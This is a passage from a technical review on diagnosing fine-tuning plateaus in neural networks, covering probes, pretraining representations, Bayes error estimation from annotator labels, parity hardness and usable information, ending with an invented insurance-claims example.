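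A successful probe can mislead too. Kutluozen, Internò and Klindt (2026), in *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?*, gave small networks inputs that depended on two hidden coordinates. A probe could recover both coordinates almost perfectly from an untrained, random network once it had about 100 hidden units. At 1,024 units, the probe did almost perfectly on random and trained networks alike, but the share of the variation in activations that followed the coordinates was about 20% for a random network, 78% for a trained one and 99% for one trained with weight decay. This share probably matters for fine-tuning, because gradient descent learns large features faster than small ones.

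Activations can also contain leftovers from earlier processing that later layers never use, as *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) points out.

The gap between the scores of a probe and full fine-tuning roughly indicates how much the model still had to learn, and *Emergent Semantic Role Understanding in Language Models* (2026) uses it this way. If a random network scores 20%, a probe on the pretrained model 60% and full fine-tuning 80%, about two thirds of the improvement over the random network was available before fine-tuning. The remaining third could come from new features or from better use of old ones.

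### Facts a model can recite but not use

Allen-Zhu and Li (2023), in *Physics of Language Models*, trained language models from scratch on biographies of 100,000 invented people. They then fine-tuned the models on questions about half of the people, such as where someone was born, and tested them on questions about the other half. When each person had only one biography, the models memorised the text but scored poorly on the test questions, in the worst cases close to zero. Larger models, longer pretraining and different fine-tuning settings did not help. Accuracy improved a good deal when the pretraining text gave the same facts in varied wording or sentence order.

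Probes suggested that a model pretrained on one biography per person tied the facts to the surrounding words as well as to the name, so a question containing only the name was not enough to retrieve them. In models pretrained on varied biographies, the activations at a person's name already encoded the facts in nearly linear form. A lack of capacity can't explain the failure, because models with one biography per person reached 86.6% on the test questions when Allen-Zhu and Li mixed the training questions into pretraining.

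Larger models trained on ordinary text have a similar problem. Mehri and Schütze (2026), in *Knowledge That Is Linear Before Fine-Tuning Generalizes After It*, took relations that models already knew, such as which continent a place is in, and replaced each answer with an arbitrary word. Europe might become "crab" and Asia "zebra". They fine-tuned a model on some places without explaining the rule, then tested it on the others. A model that learns to answer "crab" for Paris should also answer "crab" for Munich if it can use what it knows about continents.

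They did this with 70 relations and eleven models of 2 to 27 billion parameters. Every model learned its training examples perfectly, but accuracy on the held-out subjects varied widely between relations. Within each model, this accuracy correlated at 0.87 to 0.92 with how well a linear probe could read the original relation before fine-tuning. The correlation was still 0.70 to 0.82 after controlling for the model's recall of the original facts, the numbers of answers and training subjects, and how often the subjects appear in pretraining text.

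Some of this agreement is to be expected, because the probe and the fine-tuned model both had to generalise from the same few subjects. Mehri and Schütze also didn't vary how readable each relation was, so they can't show that readability caused the difference. But their results suggest that recall is a poor test of whether fine-tuning can build on a fact.

### Reusing, refining and learning features

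Fine-tuning can reuse pretrained features as they are, adjust them or learn new ones. Anguita, Locatello and colleagues (2026), in *A Theory of How Pretraining Shapes Inductive Bias in Fine-Tuning*, work out when each is best in a very simple network, where the coefficient on each input feature is the difference between two products of weights. Fine-tuning keeps the first-layer weights from pretraining, resets the output weights and continues until the network fits its examples exactly. Many sets of coefficients usually fit, and gradient descent selects the set with the lowest total cost. A coefficient β costs

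q(β) = (κ/4) · [1 − √(1 + z²) + z·arcsinh(z)], with z = 2β/κ

The number κ differs between features and depends on the coefficient β₀ that the feature had after pretraining:

κ = 2c(1 + λ)(1 + √(1 + (β₀/c)²)) + γ²

Here c is the overall scale of the weights before pretraining, and γ is the size of the output weights after they are reset. The balance between layers, λ, ranges from −1 (the output layer starts out much larger than the first) to 1 (the first layer starts out much larger).

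With c = 0.001, λ = 0 and γ = 0, the penalty for a coefficient of 1 is 0.23 on a feature that had a coefficient of 1 after pretraining, and 2.95 on one that pretraining did not use. Fine-tuning therefore favours old features but can still learn a new one if the examples require it. When κ is large, the penalty grows with the square of the coefficient, which favours using many features. When κ is small, it grows almost in proportion to the coefficient, which favours using a few.

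| What fine-tuning does | Starting weights | When this helps |
|---|---|---|
| Reuses old features with little change | Small overall, larger in the first layer | The task needs most of the old features |
| Reuses and refines old features | Small overall, with λ in between | The task needs a few of the old features |
| Learns new features regardless of pretraining | Much larger in the output layer, which is then reset to near zero | The task needs a few new features |
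| Keeps features fixed but gains nothing from pretraining | Large overall, or a large reset | No benefit from shared features or from needing only a few |

In Anguita and colleagues' main comparison, pretraining used 10% of the available features. Lowering λ made generalisation worse when the new task needed all of those features, but better when it needed only a tenth of them. They also prove that no starting weights can maximise both the preference for old features and the preference for using few features. The network fits its training examples in every case, so the choice of starting weights affects how many examples it needs before it does well on new ones.

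The idea was tested on a ResNet pretrained on 98 classes of CIFAR-100 and fine-tuned on the other two, with 50 random splits. Smaller starting weights in the earlier layers improved generalisation, as predicted, while larger weights overall made it worse. But the experiment did not control how many features the classes shared, and according to the paper, depth and nonlinearity may limit how well the theory applies to large networks.

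Learning a feature that pretraining never supplied is harder. In *Two-Timescale Fine-tuning Provably Learns New Features for Two-Layer ReLU Networks*, Boursier and Flammarion (2026) study a network that already has m of the m + 1 features the task needs, plus one spare unit with small random weights. Training only the output layer can't add the missing feature, so the error can't fall below a certain level. If the output layer learns much faster than the hidden layer, the spare unit can learn the feature while the old ones stay nearly unchanged. The number of examples required grows with the number of inputs to the network but not with m.

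Even then, the spare unit makes little progress for a time proportional to m, because the signal for the missing feature starts at only about 1/m of its later strength. The unit then improves quickly, so someone who stopped training during the plateau might wrongly conclude that the network couldn't learn the feature. The unit can also settle on a wrong solution if its random starting direction is unlucky, although this is improbable when the number of inputs is much larger than m².

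In an experiment with 20 old features, 500 inputs and 4,000 examples, every method except linear probing reached nearly zero training loss. The best test results came from using different learning rates for the two layers and from penalising changes to the hidden weights. Both took many more epochs than ordinary fine-tuning.

### The same pretraining with different seeds

In *Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization*, Yang and Park (2026) changed the representation directly and measured the effect on a plateau. They pretrained 278 small transformers that differed only in their random seed, which sets the initial weights and the order of the data. The data were statements about 5,175 cities, such as the distance between two of them. Each city appeared as a code number without its coordinates, so a model had to infer the map from the statements.

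The fine-tuning task was to compute the signed angle between two lines, each joining a pair of cities, to within 10 degrees. In every training example, either all four cities were in the Americas or all four were elsewhere. The generalisation test combined cities from both groups.

The models' final pretraining losses were within 5% of each other, and their median in-distribution accuracy after fine-tuning was 0.89. Yet each model's best accuracy on the mixed questions ranged from 0.07 to 0.50, where guessing gives 0.06. Yang and Park treat any accuracy up to 0.205 as a failure to generalise, and 216 of the 278 models failed by this measure.

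Pretraining loss only weakly predicted which models would succeed. The 10% of models with the lowest loss included only two of the 15 best. When Yang and Park fine-tuned 266 of the models from checkpoints with almost identical loss, accuracy still ranged from 0.08 to 0.45. In a random sample of 43 models, each fine-tuned ten times, the pretraining seed accounted for 74% of the variance. Han and colleagues had found that larger language models pretrained with different weight decay sometimes had similar pretraining losses but different accuracy after fine-tuning.

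### Supplying the correct map

To test whether the representation was responsible, Yang and Park added each city's true coordinates to the model's activations throughout pretraining and fine-tuning. Accuracy on the mixed questions rose from 0.17 to 0.90. When they shuffled the coordinates, giving each city a consistent but wrong location, accuracy on these questions stayed at 0.17. In-distribution accuracy was high in all three conditions, at 0.93 without coordinates, 0.97 with the true ones and 0.87 with the shuffled ones. The improvement on mixed questions therefore came from the correct geometry rather than from an extra label for each city.

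This is direct evidence that the task's intrinsic difficulty did not cause the plateau. A city's code number determines its location, and the four locations determine the angle, so the Bayes error was zero with or without the added coordinates. The ceiling rose from 0.17 to 0.90 on the same task with the same examples, and a better representation could not have raised it if the task had set the limit.

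The experiment doesn't show that ordinary pretraining could produce such a good map. The models relied on the coordinates they were given, and accuracy fell to chance or below when Yang and Park removed them at test time. The plateau also appeared only out-of-distribution, since in-distribution scores were high.

### Copying a representation and copying outputs

In a second experiment, the models received no coordinates. Yang and Park took a model that generalised well, the teacher, and trained a poor one to match its activations after the fifth of six layers, using the loss

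‖h₅(x; θ) − h₅(x; θ_teacher)‖²

They did this first on ordinary pretraining text and then kept using the loss during fine-tuning. For comparison, they trained the same poor models to match the teacher's next-token probabilities. The last column of the table is for a model whose pretraining data never related a city in the Americas to one elsewhere, and which had learned two separate maps.

| Training | Poor model A | Poor model B | Model with two maps |
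|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 0.096 | 0.075 | 0.080 |
| Copying the teacher's outputs | 0.073 | 0.073 | 0.078 |
| Copying the teacher's representation | 0.280 | 0.271 | 0.320 |

Copying the outputs brought the models' predictions closer to the teacher's. For model A, the divergence from the teacher fell from 0.060 to 0.026, but accuracy on the mixed questions didn't improve. Giving the output loss five times the weight raised accuracy only to 0.110. Evidently, two models can make nearly the same predictions on pretraining text but differ in what they can learn from fine-tuning.

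Structure missing after pretraining can be hard to add later. Yang and Park gave pretrained two-map models statements linking the two groups, and none of 25 runs generalised. These statements would have produced a joint map during pretraining but did not produce one afterwards, at least in the amount they used.

Copying a representation recovered only part of the gain from the true coordinates, and it worked poorly unless the copying loss was kept during fine-tuning. When copying was done first and followed by ordinary fine-tuning, model A reached 0.20 and then fell back to 0.13. The method also needs a better model to copy from, which someone with a single stalled model may not have.

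### Limiting how much the representation can change

The models that generalised poorly still did well on the kind of questions they were trained on, which is odd if they lacked a suitable map. Yang and Park suspected that fine-tuning had reshaped these models' representations to fit the examples. Across the models, those whose parameters changed more during fine-tuning tended to generalise worse (correlation −0.40).

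They therefore fine-tuned all 278 models again with a penalty for moving the fifth-layer activations away from their recent values. They periodically updated the penalty's target to follow the model, so the representation could still change, but only slowly. In-distribution accuracy, which had been high for most models, now ranged from 0.10 to 0.86. Models with poor representations could no longer fit even the ordinary questions, while those that could fit them tended to generalise too. A threshold of 0.70 on this accuracy, which can be measured without any mixed questions, separated the models that generalised from the rest quite well.

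This supports their explanation, but the penalty has to be the right strength. When they tied two good models strongly to their original pretrained activations, both lost much of their ability to generalise. A model that fails under a strong penalty may therefore only have needed to change its activations more.

The models also rank differently under the penalty than after ordinary fine-tuning. When Yang and Park copied 274 teachers into the same poor model, its accuracy correlated at 0.70 with the teachers' scores under the penalty. A smaller test with 29 teachers found no such link to their scores after ordinary fine-tuning (the correlation was −0.21). A good score after ordinary fine-tuning is therefore not a reliable sign that a model's representation is worth copying.

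Yang and Park could not identify the property that makes a representation good. Simple measures of its geometry had a correlation of at most 0.16 with generalisation. A linear probe for the angle did better, but the top tenth of models by probe score included only seven of the 15 best.

### Replications in Pythia

Pythia is a family of open language models whose developers trained the 160- and 410-million-parameter versions ten times each with different seeds. Yang and Park fine-tuned these models on facts such as which city an invented person lives in and which country that city is in. The training data also included questions about which country a person lives in, but only for 240 of the 400 people. Yang and Park then tested the models on the same question for the other 160, which required combining the person's city with the city's country.

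The worst 160M model scored 0.222 after ordinary fine-tuning. Keeping its tenth-layer activations close to their earlier values raised this to 0.256, and copying that layer from a stronger model raised it to 0.403. For two weak 410M models, copying layer 20 or 22 of 24 raised accuracy from 0.278 to 0.47–0.56 in one and from 0.370 to 0.48–0.55 in the other. This was clearly better than the control in 22 of 24 settings. Copying outputs again made little difference.

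The method did not work at every depth. Copying layer 2 of the smaller model added nothing beyond the control, and an early attempt on the larger one, with middle layers and a heavier copying loss, failed. Yang and Park chose the deeper layers and lighter loss after that failure, so the reported gains may be somewhat inflated. The facts were about invented people, so the teachers could not have learned them in pretraining. The teachers may have passed on a better way of combining facts, but the experiment doesn't establish this. It is unknown whether either result holds for models with billions of parameters.

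### When more pretraining stops helping

An older line of research asks whether better pretraining keeps improving performance on later tasks. Abnar, Dehghani and colleagues (2021), in *Exploring the Limits of Large Scale Pre-training*, collected more than 4,800 experiments with image models of 10 million to 10 billion parameters. As accuracy on the pretraining task rose, accuracy on most of the later tasks levelled off. They described this with a power law with a floor, like the one for sample-size curves but with the pretraining error in place of the number of examples:

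e_later = k · (e_pretraining)^α + e_floor

The error floor changed with the pretraining dataset and the number of labelled examples, so it was not simply the Bayes error of the later task. The change with the pretraining dataset is stronger evidence for this, because having few labelled examples itself causes errors. Most of these experiments trained a linear classifier on frozen features with at most 25 examples per class. They therefore measured how easily a linear classifier could use the features to tell the classes apart, not what full fine-tuning could achieve.

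Abnar and colleagues conclude that performance levels off when the pretrained network lacks the detailed features a task needs. But for images of colorectal tissue, features from layer 5 or 6 worked better than those from the last layer. The earlier layers evidently held useful information that the later layers made harder to use.

*UltraBERT* (Park, Lee and Kang, 2026) reports similar limits with full fine-tuning of text encoders like BERT, which learn by filling in hidden words. The encoders were pretrained on up to 8.8 trillion tokens, but their scores after fine-tuning stopped improving at around 1 to 2 trillion, although the pretraining loss kept falling. This limit changed with the share of words hidden. Hiding 6% instead of 30% raised the average on GLUE, a set of language-understanding tests, from 88.3 to 89.5. Hiding 50% lowered GLUE scores but raised the average on a set of search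 tests from 44.2 to 45.0. The best representation therefore depended on the task, and both plateaus were below the highest scores possible on their tasks. In the same study, a 1.7-billion-parameter model that predicts the next token scored higher after instruction tuning the longer it was pretrained, so the early limit may be specific to encoders.

Probes and full fine-tuning can also lead to different conclusions about whether more pretraining or a larger model helps. In *LaBraM at Scale* (2026), which covers models of brain-wave recordings, going from the smallest to the largest encoder raised accuracy after full fine-tuning by 1.6 to 2.7 points, but linear probes improved less consistently. *How Well Do Large-Scale Chemical Language Models Transfer to Downstream Tasks?* (2026) found that fine-tuned performance levelled off early in pretraining, while probe performance tended to get worse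 as pretraining continued. A falling probe score therefore doesn't mean fine-tuned performance will fall, because fine-tuning can reorganise features that a linear classifier has trouble using.

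## When the task itself sets the limit

Even the best representation cannot supply an answer that the input doesn't determine. For example, an X-ray may be too blurred to show whether a bone is broken. People call such a task difficult, but they also use the word when the X-ray is clear and a clerk recorded the wrong diagnosis, or when an exact rule links the input to the label but training fails to find it. The training curve can look equally flat in all three cases, but only blurred scans and clerical mistakes in the test set put a ceiling on measured accuracy. In the third case, a model that found the rule would score 100%.

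### The Bayes error

Suppose a task has two classes, 0 and 1, and let η(x) be the probability that input x has label 1. The best possible prediction is the more probable label, and it is wrong with probability min(η, 1 − η). Averaging over inputs gives the Bayes error:

Bayes error = E[min(η(x), 1 − η(x))]

With more than two classes, the quantity to average is 1 minus the probability of the most likely class.

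Take a set of comments that many annotators have marked as rude or not rude. On 80% of the comments, 98% of annotators choose the same label. On the other 20%, only 60% do. If the test label for each comment comes from one annotator picked at random, the best possible classifier has an error of

0.8 × 0.02 + 0.2 × 0.40 = 0.016 + 0.080 = 0.096

and the accuracy ceiling is 90.4%. The contested fifth of the comments accounts for five sixths of the error. A model that levels off at 90% on this test has almost nothing left to gain, however many more comments it trains on.

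The ceiling depends on what the input includes. If each comment came with the surrounding conversation, annotators might agree more often and the Bayes error would fall.

### Careless annotators and wrong labels

The same agreement figures could come from annotators who would all agree if they paid attention. In that case, every comment has a correct label, and the 40% who disagree with the majority on contested comments are making mistakes. A classifier that always gives the correct label would still score only 90.4% against one recorded label per comment.

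Collecting more labels per comment raises the measured ceiling. If the test label is the majority vote of 25 annotators, it matches the more common answer on about 85% of the contested comments, and the ceiling rises to 96.9%. The rise is the same whether the annotators are careless or truly disagree, so it can't show which case applies. The majority vote gets closer to the truth if they are careless, but only records which opinion is more common if they disagree. Asking the same people again would help tell the two cases apart, since careless annotators will often change their answers and those with firm opinions usually won't.

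Mistakes in the training labels do not limit accuracy in the same way. *Analyzing the Effect of Noise in LLM Fine-tuning* (2026) randomly flipped some training labels before fine-tuning three language models to classify reviews as positive or negative. The table gives the models' accuracy in per cent.

| Model | No labels flipped | 20% flipped | 30% flipped | 40% flipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 91.3 | 90.7 | 88.8 | 75.5 |
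| Qwen2-0.5B | 94.4 | 90.7 | 81.6 | 57.7 |
| Llama-2-7B | 94.1 | 91.6 | 95.1 | 85.1 |

With 20% of the training labels flipped, all three models scored above 90%, so they were more accurate than the labels they learned from. (If 20% of the test labels had also been flipped, a perfect model would have scored 80%.) Random mistakes don't consistently point to any one wrong rule, so a model can still learn the correct pattern. Llama-2 scored higher with 30% of the labels flipped than with clean labels, which suggests that single runs vary by a few points. Typing and grammar errors in the reviews changed accuracy by less than half a point.

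If annotators consistently make the same mistake, such as marking sarcastic praise as positive, a model will learn to make it too, and this will raise its score on a test set labeled by the same annotators.

### Estimating the limit from soft labels

A soft label is the probability η for a single item. In 2023, Ishida and colleagues proposed estimating the Bayes error by averaging min(η, 1 − η) over a dataset, which doesn't require the inputs. With exact soft labels for 10,000 items, the estimate is within 0.7 percentage points of the true value at least 95% of the time.

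Nobody has exact soft labels, so researchers usually average several annotators' answers, which makes the estimated Bayes error too low. Suppose three annotators label each comment in the example. On a contested comment, all three agree 28% of the time by chance, which makes the comment look certain. Otherwise the minority share is one third. The average minority share on contested comments is therefore 0.24 instead of 0.40, and the estimated Bayes error for the whole set is 0.064 instead of 0.096. This puts the accuracy ceiling at 93.6%, so someone whose model had stopped at 90.4% would try to gain three more points that no model can reach. With a single annotator per comment, the estimated error is always zero.

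Ushio and colleagues prove that averaged labels can bias the estimate of a task's lowest achievable error only downward. With m annotators, this bias shrinks as 1/m on items with a clear majority, but can shrink as slowly as 1/√m on items where opinion is evenly split. For a two-class version of CIFAR-10 with about 50 labels per image, they show that the estimate is at most 0.28 percentage points too low on average, whereas the earlier bound allowed an error of 56 points.

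Soft labels can also make the limit look too high. The people who supplied the 50 labels saw the images shrunk to 32 by 32 pixels, while the original labels were assigned to the full-size versions. Their extra uncertainty raised the estimated Bayes error above the 0.05% error rate of an existing image model, even though no model should be able to beat the Bayes error. Annotators who understate their confidence would cause the same problem.

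Ushio and colleagues show that calibrating soft labels is not enough to ensure an accurate estimate of the Bayes error. Calibration adjusts the labels so that, for example, 70% of the items marked 0.7 have label 1. Suppose a collection is half cats and half dogs, all easy to tell apart, and every picture has a soft label of 0.5. These labels are perfectly calibrated, but they give an estimated Bayes error of 50% when the true value is zero.

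Ushio and colleagues recommend isotonic calibration, which sorts the items by soft label and fits a non-decreasing curve to their ordinary 0-or-1 labels. As long as the soft labels rank the items correctly, the resulting estimate approaches the true Bayes error as the dataset grows.

Most fine-tuning datasets have one label per item and no soft labels. In *Bayes Error Rate Estimation in Difficult Situations*, Wheat, v. Mohrenschildt and Habibi (2025) tested methods for estimating the Bayes error rate from such data, using artificial problems where the true rate is known. The most accurate method needed at least 1,000 examples per class to keep the 95% range of errors below five percentage points, and 2,500 when the inputs had just four features. Text and images have far more than four features, so these methods offer little help with a typical fine-tuning subset.

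### When one class is rare

A model can reach the accuracy ceiling without learning anything. Suppose 90% of the parts from a factory are sure to be sound, and each of the other 10% has a 40% chance of being faulty. The Bayes error, the lowest error rate any model can achieve, is 0.1 × 0.4 = 4%, and a model that calls every part sound achieves it.

The balanced error rate averages the error rates on the two classes. The model that labels every part as sound has a balanced error of 50%, because it misses every fault and wrongly flags no sound parts. A model that flags all the doubtful parts catches every fault and wrongly flags 6.25% of the sound parts, for a balanced error of 3.1%. Another common measure, AUC, is the probability that a model gives a randomly chosen faulty part a higher score than a randomly chosen sound one, with ties counting as half.

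Ushio, Ishida and Sugiyama (2026), in *Bayes-Optimal BER and AUC*, extend the soft-label approach to both measures. With θ as the share of items in class 1, and η and η′ as the soft labels of two items drawn independently, the best attainable values are

lowest balanced error = E[½ · min(η/θ, (1 − η)/(1 − θ))]

highest AUC = 1 − E[min(η(1 − η′), η′(1 − η))] / (2θ(1 − θ))

For the factory, θ = 0.04, which gives 3.1% and 0.97. Both formulas divide by θ, so small errors in the data matter more when one class is rare. In a test on artificial data, distorted soft labels again gave badly wrong estimates, and isotonic calibration corrected them.

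On real data nobody knows the true limit, so researchers need another way to check an estimator. FeeBee, a method that the same paper extends to balanced error and AUC, adds noise to the labels. If coin flips replace a share ν of the labels, the Bayes error becomes (1 − ν) times its old value plus ν/2. Suppose the best known classifier has an error of 10%, so the Bayes error lies between 0% and 10%. With ν = 0.2, the Bayes error on the noisy data must lie between 10% and 18%, so an estimator that gives 8% is wrong. The permitted range narrows as the noise increases, which makes a constant bias easier to detect.

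### A ceiling that moves with the estimator

The choice of estimator can decide whether a plateau looks like a ceiling. Inoshita (2026), in *Bias-Corrected Ceilings of Emotion Predictability from Human Label Variation*, examined GoEmotions, a collection of online comments with emotion labels from about three annotators each. With the emotions merged into seven groups, a public classifier disagreed with a randomly chosen annotator 38.8% of the time. Inoshita calculated the share of this error that no classifier could avoid:

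R = estimated Bayes error / classifier's error

An R of 1 means the classifier has reached the limit, and an R of 0.38 means 62% of its error is avoidable. Inoshita used half of each comment's annotators to estimate the limit and the other half to score the classifier, so that the estimate would not fit the same chance errors as the test labels.

R ranged from 0.38 to 1.03 for the same classifier, depending on how the annotators' disagreement was treated. Taking the disagreement at face value gave about 0.52. Correcting for the small number of annotators raised R to between 0.90 and 1.03, and a value above 1 suggests that the estimated limit is too high. Leaving out that correction and treating part of the disagreement as carelessness gave 0.38.

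To separate carelessness from real disagreement, Inoshita assumed that each annotator usually gives a considered answer and otherwise a random one. Because each annotator labels many comments, the data show how often each one disagrees with the others. The adjustment had a large effect on two other tasks. Irony had looked more ambiguous than offensiveness, but the unavoidable error turned out to be almost the same for both, at 13.9% and 13.7%.

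Inoshita concludes only that at least about 33% of the classifier's error on GoEmotions is unavoidable. Even this lower limit depends on the assumption that careless answers are random. If some annotators shared a misunderstanding of what counts as annoyance, the method would count their mistakes as real disagreement, and clearer instructions could remove some of the "unavoidable" error. The estimates also depend on the choice of categories, as merging the seven groups of emotions into four lowered the uncorrected estimate of the Bayes error from 25.8% to 22.7%.

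### Contested examples and slow learning

If disagreement between annotators limits what a model can learn, the effect should appear in individual examples. Steele (2026), in *Annotation Entropy Predicts Per-Example Learning Dynamics in LoRA Fine-Tuning*, tested this on natural language inference with sentence pairs, each labelled by 100 annotators. Steele measured disagreement as the entropy −Σ p ln p, where p is the share of annotators choosing each of the three labels, and learning speed as the average loss on the pair over 39 checkpoints.

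Disagreement and average loss were positively correlated in all 25 combinations of model, dataset and training method, with rank correlations from 0.06 to 0.43. The highest came from full fine-tuning, and the highest for LoRA was 0.42. Even the strongest correlation leaves more than 80% of the variation between examples unexplained.

Part of the correlation comes from how Steele measured learning. The loss compares the model's prediction with the majority label. A model that has learned exactly how people answer gives that label a probability of 0.98 on a clear pair and 0.6 on a contested one, so its losses are 0.02 and 0.51. The contested pair would therefore seem to be learned more slowly even if the model learned both equally fast.

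Steele also found that the loss on contested pairs rose during training with LoRA. For RoBERTa with a rank-4 adapter, it rose by 0.17 while the loss on clear pairs fell by 0.59. Under full fine-tuning, the loss fell by 0.75 on contested pairs and by 1.05 on clear pairs. Steele attributes the rise to the adapter's low rank, but every run used the same learning rate, and LoRA usually needs a higher one than full fine-tuning. BERT with a rank-1 adapter ended at 33.3% accuracy, which is chance level for three labels, so some of the adapters had barely learned the task. The pairs were also part of the training data, so full fine-tuning could lower their loss by memorising the majority labels. The rising loss is therefore weak evidence that low rank keeps a model from learning ambiguous examples.

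### An exact rule that training can't find

Parity is the standard example of a task that is hard for gradient descent even though its Bayes error is zero. The input is a string of d bits, and the label indicates whether the number of ones in certain positions is odd or even. The learner isn't told which positions matter, but ordinary algebra (Gaussian elimination) can find them from a little more than d examples.

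In *Failures of Gradient-Based Deep Learning*, Shalev-Shwartz, Shamir and Shammah (2017) trained a network large enough to compute any parity of its input bits. Accuracy fell as the number of bits grew, and at about 30 bits the network did no better than guessing within a reasonable training time.

The problem is that a nearly correct guess is no better than a bad one. If the relevant positions are 1, 4 and 7, a rule that uses 1, 4 and 8 is right on exactly half of all inputs, so nothing in the loss shows that it is close. There are 2^d possible sets of positions, and Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues prove that the gradient is almost the same whichever set is correct. Its variance across the possible sets is at most

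G² / 2^d

where G measures how strongly the network's output responds to its weights. At 30 bits, that is about a billionth of G². The bound holds for any architecture, so a larger network doesn't remove the obstacle.

This argument covers a randomly chosen parity, so a particular parity might still be easy. Shoshani and Shamir (2025), in *Hardness of Learning Fixed Parities with Neural Networks*, prove that every parity over many bits is hard for a network with one hidden layer trained by gradient descent with added random noise. The number of steps needed grows exponentially with the number of relevant bits, even though a network with one more hidden unit than relevant bits can compute the answer perfectly.

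If only a few bits matter, training can succeed after a long plateau. In *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning* (2022), Barak, Edelman and colleagues trained many kinds of network on strings of up to 30 bits, of which two to four mattered. With a suitable learning rate, each kind reached 100% accuracy within 100,000 steps in at least a fifth of runs. Most accuracy curves stayed near 50% for a long time and then rose suddenly.

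Barak and colleagues conclude that the network's weights improve steadily during the plateau, without any visible change in accuracy or loss. If the networks had been searching at random, some of the million runs on one small problem would have succeeded near the start, but none did. The time to success also depended mainly on the initial weights and much less on which examples the network saw. Anyone who stopped training during the plateau could easily have mistaken it for a Bayes error of 50%.

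Giving the model intermediate answers can make the same rule learnable. *Transformers Provably Learn to Internalize Chain-of-Thought* (2026) proves that when the relevant bits are a fixed share of a long input, gradient-based training on final answers alone can't do better than guessing in any practical number of steps. A curriculum that starts with the intermediate steps written out and then removes them in stages overcomes this limit. In experiments in *Ceiling of a Task* (He, Fan and colleagues, 2026), small transformers learned parity in 15 of 18 runs when they received the correct running answer at every position during training.

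### Information that a model can use

Parity shows that the input can determine the label completely while a given kind of model gets nothing from it. In 2020, Yilun Xu and colleagues proposed a measure of this, called V-information or usable information. V stands for a family of models, such as all linear classifiers or all fine-tuned versions of BERT. Let H_V(Y) be the lowest average loss, in bits, that any model in the family can reach without seeing the input, and H_V(Y | X) the lowest it can reach with the input. The usable information is

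I_V(X → Y) = H_V(Y) − H_V(Y | X)

*Understanding Dataset Difficulty with V-Usable Information* (Ethayarajh et al., 2021) treats a low value of V-usable information as a sign that a dataset is difficult for a given model family. The paper also defines a score for a single example. It is the base-2 logarithm of the probability that a model trained with inputs gives the correct label, minus the same logarithm for a model trained without inputs. With two equally common labels, the model without inputs gives each a probability of 0.5. If the model with inputs gives the correct label a probability of 0.9, the score is 0.85 bits. If it gives 0.2, the score is −1.32 bits, which means the input has lowered the probability of the correct label.

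Difficulty in this sense depends on both the task and the model family. More random label errors lower the usable information even if the models stay the same, while a better pretrained model can raise it on unchanged data. *Data Checklist* (2024) explains that a good representation adds no new information to the input but can make more of it usable. Supplying the true map in the city experiment had this effect.

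Estimates of usable information depend on training as well as capacity. Usable information is defined by the best model in the family, but researchers have to estimate it with the model that training produces. For example, a sufficiently wide one-hidden-layer network can compute the parity of many bits, so the usable information about that label is one full bit. Estimating it by training such a network would give a value near zero.

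A limit of one model family can also look like a limit of the task. In work by He and colleagues, "ceiling" means the best accuracy a transformer can reach when it answers in a fixed number of passes. One of their tasks was to combine a sequence of up to 128 moves, each drawn from a set of 60, and name the single move with the same effect. Each sequence has exactly one right answer, so the Bayes error is zero. On the longest sequences, four-layer models that answered at once did no better than guessing (1 in 60), while models that wrote down each intermediate result were always right.

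### Human accuracy and agreement between models

A classifier can beat human performance, which people often take as the ceiling, without any unusual ability. In the rude-comment example, two randomly chosen annotators agree on 96.1% of the clear comments and 52% of the contested ones, or 87.3% overall. A classifier that always gives the more common answer agrees with a random annotator 90.4% of the time. Richie and colleagues (2022), cited by Inoshita, also found in simulations that agreement between annotators is not an upper limit for models. Humans may also miss patterns that a model can detect, such as faint textures in a scan. But a doctor who knows the patient's history can do better than any model that sees only the scan.

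When several models stop improving at the same score, the task may have set the limit, but the models may also share a weakness. Four fine-tuned classifiers in Inoshita's study had error rates of 38.2% to 41.9% on GoEmotions, and the largest did no better than the best of the smaller ones. Inoshita takes this as a sign that a larger model does not overcome the limit. But models trained on similar text and the same labels can all learn the same shortcut or fail to learn the same distinction. On parity tasks, most of the network types that Barak and colleagues tested would have scored about 50% if training had stopped early, though all of them could learn to answer every question correctly.

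## Experiments that tell the causes apart

Changing a model's data, labels or adapter should have different effects depending on what caused the plateau. An experimenter can write down the effects expected for each cause in advance, then check which appear.

*Marginals Before Conditionals* (2026) uses this approach to test seven possible mechanisms for a training plateau on an artificial task. One was that random noise in the gradients helps a model escape the plateau. If so, more noise should shorten the plateau, but adding noise through the learning rate made the escape 3.6 times slower. The paper counts six of the seven mechanisms as clearly falsified. In one of those six tests, corrupting a fifth of the labels delayed the escape 16-fold, but it also made the task harder, so the cause of the delay is unclear.

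### Rival predictions

The table shows what to expect when only one cause is present. Limited capacity has two rows, one for storage and one for representation. In balanced data, counterexamples are common enough that the shortcut no longer predicts the label. Relabelling means correcting the test labels or replacing them with the majority vote of many annotators.

| Cause | Training fit | Counterexample accuracy | Items lost since the base model | Replay or lower learning rate | Balanced data | Higher rank or full fine-tuning | Better representation | Relabelling |
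|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forgetting | Good | Like other items | Many | Score rises | Little change | No gain, perhaps worse | Little change | Little change |
| Shortcut | Good | Much lower | Mostly counterexamples | Little change | Counterexample score rises | Little change | May help | Little change |
| Too little storage | Poor | Like other items | Few | No gain, perhaps worse | Little change | Fit and score rise | Little change | Little change |
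| Poor representation | Usually good | Like other items | Few | Little change | Little change | Little change | Score rises | Little change |
| Label ceiling | Good only if the model memorises | Like other items | Few, mostly contested | Little change | Little change | Little change | Little change | Measured score rises |

Failed optimisation has no row because it can look the same as several of the other causes. It leads to a poor training fit, as a full adapter does, and a lower learning rate may fix it, as with forgetting. It also takes little effort to check, so this check comes first. The next steps, in order, are to count gained and lost items, test counterexamples, vary the data, vary the capacity, estimate the label ceiling and intervene on the representation.

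### Optimisation, the metric and lost answers

An invented example shows how to combine the tests. An insurer fine-tunes a model with seven billion parameters to decide whether a policy covers a claim. The policy covers only certain kinds of damage that happened during the policy period, so the model has to compare dates. The insurer trains a rank-16 LoRA adapter on 5,000 past claims for three epochs in batches of ten, which takes 1,500 updates. On 2,000 held-out claims, the base model scores 70% with a few worked examples in its prompt. The fine-tuned model reaches 78% in the first epoch and stays there.

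Checking the metric means reading some wrong answers for formatting errors and looking at held-out loss as well as accuracy. Checking optimisation means trying several learning rates and random seeds. Marek, Cho and colleagues found in *Forgetting in Language Models* (2026) that at low rates, the number of steps needed to reach a given loss is inversely proportional to the learning rate. Halving the rate without doubling the steps could therefore make a good learning rate look bad.

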